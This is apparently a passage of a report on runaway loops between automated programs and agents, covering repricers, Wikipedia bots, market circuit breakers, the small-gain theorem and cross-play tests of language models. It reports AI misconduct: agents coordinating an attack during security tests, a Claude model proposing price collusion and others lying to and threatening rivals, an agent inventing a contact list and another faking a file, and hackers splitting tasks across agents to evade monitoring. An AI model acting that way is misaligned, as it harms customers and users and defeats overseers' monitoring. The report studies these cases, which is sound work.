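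All the agents in these experiments ran on versions of Claude. Anderson reviews three of the best-known recent incidents, but each also involved agents running on a single developer's models, so they don't show how agents built on different developers' models interact. In the most striking incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other during security tests and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. One agent cited its peers' participation in its reasoning as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is uncertain how much they influenced each other.

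Evidence on mixed groups comes from simulations. Researchers use the term *cross-play* for testing a program with partners that others built or trained. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could work, trade, vote on laws and attack each other, although the rules forbade violence, theft and arson. They could die if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

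| Model | Survivors out of 10 in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT agents. Three of the ten survived. Five would have survived if each had fared as its model did in its own town, but a difference of two agents could easily be chance.

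Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. Their best evidence is that Grok agents in the mixed town committed violations at less than a tenth of their earlier rate, which the researchers attribute to better-behaved neighbours. But the Grok agents also no longer faced nine copies of themselves, so they may have had less violence to respond to. The rise among Claude agents came from three violations by a single agent, too few to show that its neighbours caused them. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while a third committed only three, so agents on the same model in the same town could behave very differently. The figures come from one run of each town, although repeated runs gave broadly similar outcomes.

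Agents in the mixed town also disagreed more. They cast more votes on proposals than agents in any other town, but barely half were in favour. Claude agents in their own town voted in favour 98% of the time, which suggests little real debate.

Some disagreement may help when goals conflict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) scores pairs of models in a negotiation on joint efficiency, or how well the two do together. When the two sides' goals were largely incompatible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini scored 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini and 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet. The advantage shrank as goals became more compatible. GPT-5 Mini paired with Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than two copies of GPT-5 Mini under strong conflict but lower under milder conflict (77.4% compared with 85.6%).

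Teams that mix different models seem to do worse when agents have to act together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival game in which some tasks need several agents to act at the same moment or hand work over within a short time. In their first trials, mixed teams made more progress on ordinary tasks than single-model teams of the same models, but did worse on the coordinated ones. Single-model teams with similar scores on ordinary tasks could also differ widely on coordinated ones. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 4.2% for coordinated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%.

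*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one or more o4-mini agents scored between the averages of 14.9 and 11.3 for teams using only one of the models. The test is preliminary. Older game-playing programs, which learned by playing with copies of themselves, usually did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models may adapt better because they learned from far more varied material.

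A single uncooperative model can still undermine cooperation in a group. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models of different sizes in the prisoner's dilemma. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, usually betrayed its partner. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other, but they betrayed the small one in return, so cooperation broke down in every mixed pair that included it. This was a sensible response to a partner that kept betraying them, much like that of the agents in the rewriting test once real sabotage had begun.

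When agents set prices, cooperation between them can harm customers, and one agent's refusal can prevent this. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, describes five runs in which competing agents shared a market. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it acknowledged in its reasoning that this was "technically collusion". Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT 5.5 never did. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 was the best at making peace in another test. Anderson expects developers to struggle with this trade-off between cooperation and competition. He notes that Claude models began lying to and threatening rivals in the same simulated market after Anthropic had trained them to resist exploitation by other agents.

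Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion without communication either. In Lee's experiment with four sellers, mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, compared with 40% for single-model markets, a difference small enough to be chance. Markets with one seller from each of four developers showed the clearest drop, capturing only 2%, though that result is also statistically uncertain. Gemini agents opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents pulled prices up, and rivals that charged a few cents less took much of the profit.

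These experiments suggest that mixing different models helps when the danger is that all agents make the same choice, but causes problems when agents need to anticipate each other's moves. Gemini and Claude agents are an exception, since they colluded more when mixed than when separate, so which models are mixed matters at least as much as whether they are mixed.

None of these studies gave agents from different developers incompatible tasks on the same computer. The prisoner's dilemma results give some reason to expect that the rewriting test would go worse with agents from different developers than with Mythos 5 alone. A truce requires all three agents to agree, so one that kept fighting could prevent it.

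## Limits, pauses and approval rules that stop a loop

Some of Anthropic's agents ended their conflict with a truce, but repricers, mail responders and most bots cannot negotiate. Their loops stop when a program reaches a limit, an exchange or website pauses activity, or a person steps in. The table compares the main safeguards by the information they require, who must install them and how they can fail.

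| Safeguard | Information required | Who installs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floor or ceiling | A sensible price range | Either seller | The price sticks at the limit while the rules still conflict |
| Minimum gap between actions | The time of the last action | The program's owner or the website | The loop continues slowly |
| Hop limit on messages | How many programs have already handled the message | Every program that handles it | One program starts a fresh count |
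| Budget | What one program has spent | The program's owner | A loop looks like a busy day |
| Trading pause | Recent prices | The exchange | Traders hurry to sell first, or sell elsewhere |
| Approval in advance | What the program will do | The website | Two sound rules conflict later |
| A named operator | Who runs each program | The website | Nobody notices the loop |

### Floors and ceilings on prices

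A seller who uses a repricer can limit a loop without help from competitors by setting a price ceiling, because a cap in either of two programs limits both prices. The ceiling can be a rough guess. At the two booksellers' rate of 27% a round, with one round a day, a price that starts at $100 passes $500 in the seventh round and $5,000 in the seventeenth, so a ceiling ten times as high lets the loop run for only ten more days.

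With a price cap, the two pricing rules still conflict, so the price stays at the cap and nobody buys the book. A price of $500 also attracts less attention than one of $23.7 million, so the cap could hide the conflict for longer. It helps if the program alerts its owner whenever the price reaches the cap.

A seller can limit price changes without knowing what the book is worth. If bordeebook's program had required a person to approve any rise of more than 20% in a day, the first round would have triggered the check. But two programs undercutting each other by a fraction of a percent would never trigger it, so they would need a minimum price.

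Each seller sets a price floor, usually based on costs, which the software has to enforce. In the RepricerExpress failure, the floors were part of the program that went wrong. If the marketplace had stored each seller's floor separately and checked new prices against it, a fault in the repricer would not have disabled the floors.

### Limits on how often a program acts

Wikipedia's ten-second wait between edits limits a bot to 8,640 edits a day. This slows a faulty bot and gives people time to react, but two bots can keep undoing each other's edits at that pace indefinitely. No reasonable speed limit would have affected Mathbot and FrescoBot, because each cycle of their loop took a month or two.

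Counting repeated actions works better when bots undo each other's edits. If Mathbot had needed its owner's approval to restore the same links a third time, the loop would have ended after about five months. Mathbot could have counted its earlier edits from the page's public history without knowing anything about FrescoBot.

The equivalent for messages is a *hop limit*. Each reply carries a counter one higher than that of the message it answers, and a program does not reply to a message whose counter has reached the limit. The right limit depends on how fast the messages multiply. If three automatic responders share a mailing list and every message draws two replies, a limit of 5 allows 62 replies in total, while a limit of 20 allows more than two million.

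A hop limit also works only if every program passes the counter on. An agent that summarizes a message and sends the summary to another agent could restart the count, as two servers caught in a loop do with the counter on internet packets.

An owner can also give an agent a budget of money, text or rounds. This reliably limits the damage one agent can do, but the budget covers only that agent's share of a loop. Suppose two owners each allow their agent $20 a day, and the agents start replying to each other at 5 cents a reply. Each agent stops after 400 replies and starts again the next morning. To its owner, it just seems to have been heavily used that day. After 30 days the two owners together have spent $1,200.

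A limit per correspondent would stop this loop much sooner. Like Moore's seven-day rule for mail responders, it works without the other side's cooperation, but it fails if the other side keeps returning under new names.

When many programs compete for one resource, its operator is best placed to set a limit. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, an agent that slowed down alone would have lost places to the others, so owners had little reason to slow their own agents. If the queue had accepted only one request a second from each agent, traffic would have fallen to about a thirtieth of its level, and each agent could have kept the same share of the places. The operator would have to count requests by agent rather than by program, because an agent can start any number of background programs.

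### Price bands for US shares

A stock exchange can set a limit that applies to every trader. The E-mini market already had a five-second pause in May 2010. From June 2010, US exchanges also paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes.

Moving price bands, known as Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD), gradually replaced that rule starting in April 2013. According to the LULD Plan's website, the SEC approved the bands as a pilot in May 2012 and made them permanent in April 2019.

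The bands depend on a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. To avoid constant small adjustments, the reference changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from it, and it stays in force for at least 30 seconds. The bands are 5% above and below the reference for shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, and 10% for most other shares. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands.

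The table follows a share in the 5% group that closed at $25 the day before and opens at the same price.

| Moment | Average over five minutes | Reference price | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | – | $25.00 | $23.75 | $26.25 |
| After a small fall | $24.80 | $25.00 | $23.75 | $26.25 |
| After a larger fall | $24.60 | $24.60 | $23.37 | $25.83 |
| Last 25 minutes of the day | $24.60 | $24.60 | $22.14 | $27.06 |

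The average of $24.80 is only 0.8% below the reference, so the bands don't move. In the last 25 minutes, the bands for this group double in width.

Suppose the lowest sell offer drops to the limit of $23.37 in the middle of the day. Trading can continue at that price for 15 seconds. If buyers take all the offers at the limit, or the sellers cancel them, the market returns to normal. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every US exchange, which it can extend by another five minutes. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause. No trade can take place below the band, so this share could not sell for a cent, as some shares did in 2010.

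The bands limit how fast a price can fall, but not how far. If a share fell steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average would stay roughly 2.5% above the current price, or a little more because of the delay in updating the reference price. The share would never reach the 5% band, yet after an hour it would be down 45%.

The exchanges set some of these percentages quickly after the flash crash. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2023), they explained that they had not had time to study how they grouped exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but usually hold many different assets. When they later studied this, they found that ordinary funds with 10% bands had slightly steadier prices than company shares with 5% bands, and they proposed moving almost all of the funds to 5% bands.

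### Whether pauses calm a share

Comparing paused shares with others is misleading, because only sharp price moves trigger a pause. A fair test needs to estimate what would have happened to the same kind of share without a pause.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares trading pauses with similar price moves from before the pause rule existed. It covers 195 of the 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014, selected because they had enough trading before and after for reliable measurement. It matches these with 1,755 moves of more than 5% within five minutes, in the same shares, between January 2009 and May 2010.

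Prices were about twice as volatile after a pause as after a comparable move without one, and the difference lasted around 30 minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened. But pauses tended to break the price trend. Traders placed orders against the earlier movement during the pause, and the orders waiting then were a good guide to where the price would settle. Some of these traders had entered the market before the pause began, apparently because the rule protected them from the worst losses.

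Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause varies between shares for reasons unrelated to their risk. With a 30-yen limit, a share priced at 1,000 yen has to move 3% to trigger a pause, while one priced at 1,500 yen has to move only 2%. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect of pauses on 500 of the largest companies from 2014 to 2021.

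By one estimate, a trading pause reduced volatility by about 31% over the following half hour. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused shares would have suggested that pauses increased it. According to order records, traders used the pause to place competitively priced orders against the initial move, which reversed about 14% of it before trading resumed.

Kasahara and Yamada suspect that the American result partly reflects other changes in the market between the two periods. The two studies also measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes the effect of traders knowing that a pause might come, whereas the Tokyo study's does not, because every share in it was subject to the rule. Most Tokyo pauses also happen at the morning opening, before continuous trading starts, and end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The Tokyo result is therefore good evidence that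 a pause can help the market absorb overnight news, but weaker evidence that it can stop a loop already under way in the middle of the day.

The benefits in Tokyo were smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling. A selling loop would do the most damage in those conditions.

Pausing one part of the market can also cause trouble in another. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the opening on 24 August 2015. Without prices for those shares, the funds were hard to value. The funds' prices fell rapidly, and there were 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products.

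The delayed openings can't explain everything that morning. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. But Hautsch and Horvath found that a share moved less closely with the rest of the market after a pause. Arbitrageurs find it harder to keep prices in line while one of the prices is missing, as may have happened to the pound in October 2016 after trading in Chicago paused.

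### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker leaves fewer places to sell, but it gives people a stronger reason to sell before it trips. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

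| Date (2016) | Index down 5% | Trading resumed | Index down 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

Trading began at 9:30 am on 7 January, and the market was open for about 13 minutes in total. That evening China's securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker, which had been in force for four trading days. The regulator said the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute.

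The regulator's explanation matches what economists call the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that a trader who would normally spread sales over the day will sell early if a halt might prevent the later ones, which pushes the price closer to the limit.

Suppose an investor has to sell a large holding today and would get a 0.5% better price by selling slowly over the next hour, but the delay would cost 3% if the market closed first. Waiting pays off on average only if the chance of a closure is below about 14%. Above that, the investor should sell everything immediately. That sale makes a closure more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell too.

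China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was already near the level that would close the market, and investors had had 15 minutes to consider that.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tested the theory with second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards a threshold, the chance of a price jump in the futures rose significantly, even after they allowed for recent returns, volatility and the number of waiting orders. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of waiting orders did not change. The researchers found no significant link between distance to the threshold and price jumps in a comparison period when the index moved far enough to trigger the breaker but no breaker was in place.

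They did not find the magnet effect in its two more familiar forms. The futures price was no more likely to keep falling as it neared the threshold, and ordinary volatility, excluding jumps, stayed about the same. Studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists. The Chinese evidence comes from many observations but only two collapses, both in the same week, so it is hard to separate the breaker's effect from whatever else was worrying investors.

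Other research supports the theory. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), presents a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches, and finds support for it in market data. In the United States, Hautsch and Horvath find unusually high volatility in the half hour before a pause.

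The magnet effect is itself a feedback loop, in which everyone also reacts to the distance to the threshold. It probably explains part of the second fall on each day in China, but the initial 5% falls seem to have had another cause, since jumps became more likely only as the index neared the limit. The E-mini pause gave traders much less reason to rush, because it lasted five seconds and could not close the market for the day.

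### Approval, contact and blocking on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's main safeguards against bot conflicts depend on people. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of bot developers and other editors, has reviewed proposed bots on English Wikipedia in some form since 2004. Geiger and Halfaker explain that a bot cannot edit articles until the group has approved it for a specific task, and that each new task needs another application. Addbot's removal of the old language links was the 32nd task its owner had submitted for approval.

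Other rules help editors trace a bot to its owner. A bot normally has its own account, and on English Wikipedia each edit must include a summary of the task. The owner has to respond when any editor raises a concern, and the group can withdraw its approval from an owner who doesn't. An administrator can also temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017, so one of them could block a bot while its owner was asleep.

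Approval did not prevent every conflict between bots. Mathbot's index and FrescoBot's tidying were both reasonable tasks, and a reviewer would have had to compare small details of the two programs' link formats to see the problem. RussBot and Cydebot conflicted only after an administrator's oversight, which reviewers of their tasks could not have foreseen.

The confirmed fights ended when someone noticed them and reached a person who could change or stop one of the bots. That took more than two years with Mathbot and FrescoBot, but only days with Cyberbot II. In another case, an administrator blocked an approved bot that had added large numbers of unnecessary notices to articles, and a second bot then removed the notices.

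Even when the owners disagreed, as they did over Mathbot's links to redirects, the rules gave them a place to argue and guidelines for settling the dispute. Geiger and Halfaker suggest judging a system like Wikipedia's by how it resolves conflicts, because some conflicts are inevitable. That is a fair test for slow disputes over links, which do little harm before they are settled, but it is less useful for a conflict that does serious damage before anybody can respond.

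By contrast, the textbook's Amazon page named the two booksellers, but they had no obligation to reply to a stranger who had noticed a problem.

Contact rules are weak if the records mislead people, as Cyberbot II's inaccurate edit summaries did. They are also too slow for loops that run in fractions of a second. A trading pause that lasts minutes rather than seconds can help with these fast loops by giving a firm's staff time to check what their programs are doing.

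### Guidance for agents

Official guidance on language-model agents has begun to include similar rules. In their August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identity and linking it to a named person responsible for it. They also recommend that agents not share login details or use their users', and that organisations record every agent's actions and messages so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. AIUC-1, a standard for agents, already requires such records. The study cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail and that interactions between agents add risks.

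Who can use these safeguards depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can apply every rule itself, and Reid and colleagues say the technology to link each agent to an owner already exists. When several companies share a system, they have to agree on the rules first. On the open internet, no single authority can require an agent to identify its owner or order it to stop. Wikipedia's rules work because every bot edits a site whose administrators can block it.

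The study describes the options at each level but does not recommend government policy. The department that commissioned it says publishing it does not commit the government to any course of action.

Some problems would remain even with complete records. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure may have no decisive step, because it came from many individually reasonable actions. Investigators could then contact each agent's named owner but still not know whose agent was at fault. If an agent has started other agents, stopping the first may also leave the rest running without supervision.

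One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent more than eight hours each looking for it over four days.

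People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching until a person ended the search. The mistake had spread even though the agents used models from different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, which would have shown that the empty file was the agents' own work.

The experiment's operators banned o3 after it had spread false information for months. They could do this because they ran the platform, and the ban applied only there.

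## Why separate testing misses these failures

Most of these safeguards limit a loop that has already started. Testing could prevent one, but owners usually test a program alone because it is the only one they have. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers also build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. A program can pass every such test and still enter a runaway loop with another program, because the loop gain depends on both programs. If a tester had given bordeebook's program a fixed rival price of $50, it would have set the same price of $63.53 every day.

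### The small-gain condition

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, is a rule for when two systems are safe to connect. It comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback in systems such as autopilots. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input.

*Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) gives a standard statement of the theorem. Suppose two systems with finite gains *g*₁ and *g*₂ feed each other. If

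*g*₁ × *g*₂ < 1,

then everything circulating in the loop stays within a fixed multiple of what enters from outside, and a temporary disturbance dies out.

If a pricing rule only multiplies a competitor's price, its gain is the multiplier. The two booksellers' multipliers had a product of 1.268, so their programs fail the condition. Two programs with profnath's rule would pass, with a product of 0.9966, but would push each other's prices down towards zero. The condition rules out runaway growth but doesn't ensure an acceptable result.

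The pair in which one seller undercuts by 0.17% and the other adds $20 also passes. The $20 counts as an outside input, and the price settles at its upper limit of 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9983), or about $11,765.

A loop that fails the condition won't necessarily run away either. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, the product of the gains would still have been 1.268, but the prices would have stopped rising.

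An owner can still apply the theorem alone. The owner of a program with a gain of 1.25 knows that any partner with a gain below 0.8 is safe. If every seller kept its program's gain below 1, every pair would be safe without a joint test. Sellers would have to agree on that limit, and the booksellers had no such agreement.

The theorem also needs a gain that holds under all conditions. In the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, the effect of each forced sale on the price grew about seventyfold within a few hours, so a gain measured in calm trading would have been useless as a bound. For agents that run on language models, it is hard even to define a number that describes their reaction to every possible message.

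Larger groups need a stricter condition. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) puts the gains between all the systems into a matrix. In the simplest case, the group is stable if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which the whole group multiplies a change in each round.

Testing programs only in pairs can miss a runaway that happens when three run together. Suppose three programs each add up the changes made by the other two and respond with 0.6 of the total. Any two of them have a loop gain of 0.36, so a change soon dies out and the pair passes the test. With all three running, a change of 100 in each produces 0.6 × 200 = 120 in each, then 144, and the changes keep growing.

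*Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) describes a way around this for systems that engineers can break down into parts. They join two parts, calculate a limit on their combined gain, and then check the next part against the combination. If the loop passes at every step, the whole system is stable. With the three programs, the last check would fail.

### Cross-play

Many programs fail when run together because they interpret the same signal differently, and a multiplier can't capture that. Coordination researchers measure it by comparing a program's score in cross-play, with unfamiliar partners, to its score in self-play, with a copy of itself or the partner it trained with. The difference shows how much the program depends on habits that only its usual partner shares.

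*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and both win a point if they choose the same one. Two programs trained together will settle on one lever, say the fourth, and score perfectly. A program from another training run may have settled on the seventh, in which case it would score nothing when paired with either of them.

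The researchers then tested agents on the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with the same method, varying only the random starting point and the shape of the neural network. Each pair played 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with one another.

The agents had developed private codes. One used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

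Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so a code that relies on a particular colour stops working. Combined with an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, other-play raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

The four training methods had self-play scores between 23.93 and 24.09, but their cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07. Someone who saw only the self-play scores would have had no reason to prefer one method to another.

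These agents still came from a single research group's code. Hu and colleagues called cross-play between training runs an easy proxy, because agents that cannot work with another run of the same code are unlikely to work with anything else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this proxy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the network type and the learning schedule, and trained each eight times. In a different cooperative game, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, not a meaningful difference.

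That result is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game. Wolski and colleagues also first discarded half the versions because their agents played badly even with their own partners, and nobody can discard bad partners on the open internet. The versions all used the same training method, as if their designers had agreed on it in advance. The researchers considered it too expensive to have separate teams write the programs from scratch.

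### Cross-play with language models

The newest tests come closer to independent design. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked five models from different companies to write programs for small cooperative games. They told the models that each program would play with other models' programs and asked them to write for that.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light for Bob without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a final score of 5. The light only helps if both players agree on what it means, and they can't talk beforehand.

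Programs averaged 9.75 when playing with themselves but −0.51 when playing with another model's program, about what Bob would get by tossing a coin. Most had relied on the light. Some matched "cat" with "on" because both come first alphabetically, so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat.

The size of the problem varied greatly between games.

| Game | Failures with itself | Failures with another model's program |
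|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, one round | 0% | 51% |
| A similar signalling game, ten rounds | 0% | 39% |
| Passing each other in a narrow tunnel | 7% | 17% |
| A card game with an obvious alphabetical code | 0% | 3% |
| Crossing a bridge that breaks under two players | 24% | 18% |
| Picking the same lever, ten rounds | 38% | 12% |

In the last two games, programs did worse when paired with copies of themselves, possibly because two identical programs that fail to coordinate once may keep failing in the same way. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of a similar failure on the road, in which two Waymo cars at a narrow passage each waited for the other to go first. Such caution works well with human drivers, who will usually go ahead, so a test among human drivers might never have revealed the problem.

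Programs written by the same model did not always agree. In the cat and dog game, Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 when each played with a copy of itself, but −7.50 when paired with a program the model had written on a separate occasion. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 10 in both cases. These averages come from only a few pairs.

More capable models were not reliably better. When models played the game themselves instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three quarters of its turns as Alice, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6% to 11%. Claude Opus 5 went from never removing it to removing it 74% of the time as the researchers let it reason for longer. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself made it do worse, because it then almost always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw.

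Adding a short shared principle to the agents' instructions helped in the cat and dog game. The principle was to avoid any action that relies on a convention they could swap for an equally good one. With it, programs from different models averaged 4.46, close to the 5 that the safe option gives. In the ten-round game, though, the principle lowered the score of two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from 96 out of 100 to 50, because they took the safe option every time instead of working out a code as they went.

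Letting agents talk to each other does not remove the difficulty. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze to solve, with each agent seeing about half of the squares. The agents could write freely to each other but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves. In one failed game, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start and finish had the same coordinates in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

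### Joint tests of the known cases

A joint test would have caught some of the known loops easily. The table shows the least that a test would have needed.

| Case | What would have exposed it | What the testers needed to think of |
|---|---|---|
| The booksellers' repricers | A few dozen simulated rounds | Nothing unusual |
| Two automatic mail responders | One message | Switching both on |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Up to two months at normal speed | Including one of 54 index pages |
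| RussBot and Cydebot | One category move | An administrator forgetting a note |
| Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT | One dead link | Using the faulty version |
| The flash crash of May 2010 | A simulated market short of buyers | How other firms' programs trade |

The repricers are the simplest case. A computer can run 41 rounds of their pricing rules in well under a second, and by the end of those rounds the price would have passed a million dollars. Other pairs of rules would need tests at several starting prices.

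Mathbot and FrescoBot would have passed a week's trial because FrescoBot returned only every month or two. Testers who could start both bots on demand could have exposed the conflict in three edits: Mathbot's, FrescoBot's, and Mathbot's again. The difficulty is knowing which of millions of pages to check.

The fund involved in the 2010 crash had sold as many contracts in one day the year before without causing a crash. Its selling program would probably also have passed a test in an ordinary simulated market, which would have given the fund more confidence in it. To find the danger, testers would have had to remove most of the buyers from the simulation, break the link to the share market and guess how dozens of rival firms' programs would react.

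A joint test does not cover later changes to the other bot. If an update introduced Cyberbot II's bug, AnomieBOT's owner could have tested the two bots together the day before the update and found nothing. AnomieBOT did not change, so its owner would have had no reason to repeat the test.

### Twenty-one million pairs

Geiger and Halfaker counted 6,522 current and former bot accounts on Wikipedia. The number of possible pairs is

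6,522 × 6,521 ÷ 2 = 21,264,981.

At one minute per pair, testing them all one after another would take 40 years.

Versions multiply the total. If every bot had gone through ten versions, there would be about 2.1 billion pairs, and there are 46 billion possible groups of three even with one version each. Testing groups cannot be skipped on the assumption that pairs are the hard part. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), agents trained with other-play dropped from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play when three played Hanabi together, a bigger loss than with two players. (*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) also tested a method that teaches agents to avoid conventions altogether. It lost almost nothing in cross-play, 20.41 against 20.52, but started from a lower score.)

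Researchers face the same problem on a much smaller scale. Davidson and colleagues had 32 models but tested only selected mixed pairs, to avoid what they called "combinatorial explosions". They also found that the result depended on which agent wrote first, so each pair needed two tests.

The total for Wikipedia overstates the work, because many of those accounts never ran at the same time and most pairs of bots never edit the same text. A new bot also needs testing only against existing bots, which would take four and a half days at one minute per bot. But every update to any bot would require another four and a half days of testing.

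Dangerous pairs can be found without testing every pair. Pan and colleagues predicted loops between internet servers by testing each server alone, so the number of tests grew with the number of servers instead of the number of pairs. Language models may be harder to predict this way, because they can answer the same message differently each time.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Some researchers claim more broadly that safety does not carry over from single agents to groups. Hammond and colleagues argue that even agents faithful to their users can come into conflict if the users want different things. The three agents that rewrote one backend are an example, since each was following its instructions. Hammond and colleagues add that errors acceptable in one agent could compound in a network of them. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to apply to the whole system of agents.

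Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group may lack a safety property that each of its members has, and may have a dangerous ability that none of them has. In Anderson's clearest example, a hacking group divided an attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The developer's monitoring missed the plan because it looked at the tasks separately. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not, and a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone.

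A group can be unsafe even when each of its members is safe. The small-gain theorem shows this for prices, and the paired agents that *Pandora's Toolbox* constructs show it for software in general. There is little evidence, however, about how often groups of ordinary agents are unsafe. The hackers meant to cause harm, so their case shows a weakness in monitoring but little about accidents. In the most striking recent incident among agents, the developer had switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test, and Anderson calls some conclusions from it speculative. Anderson also mentions a study that found it is currently easy to prevent bad ideas from spreading between agents.

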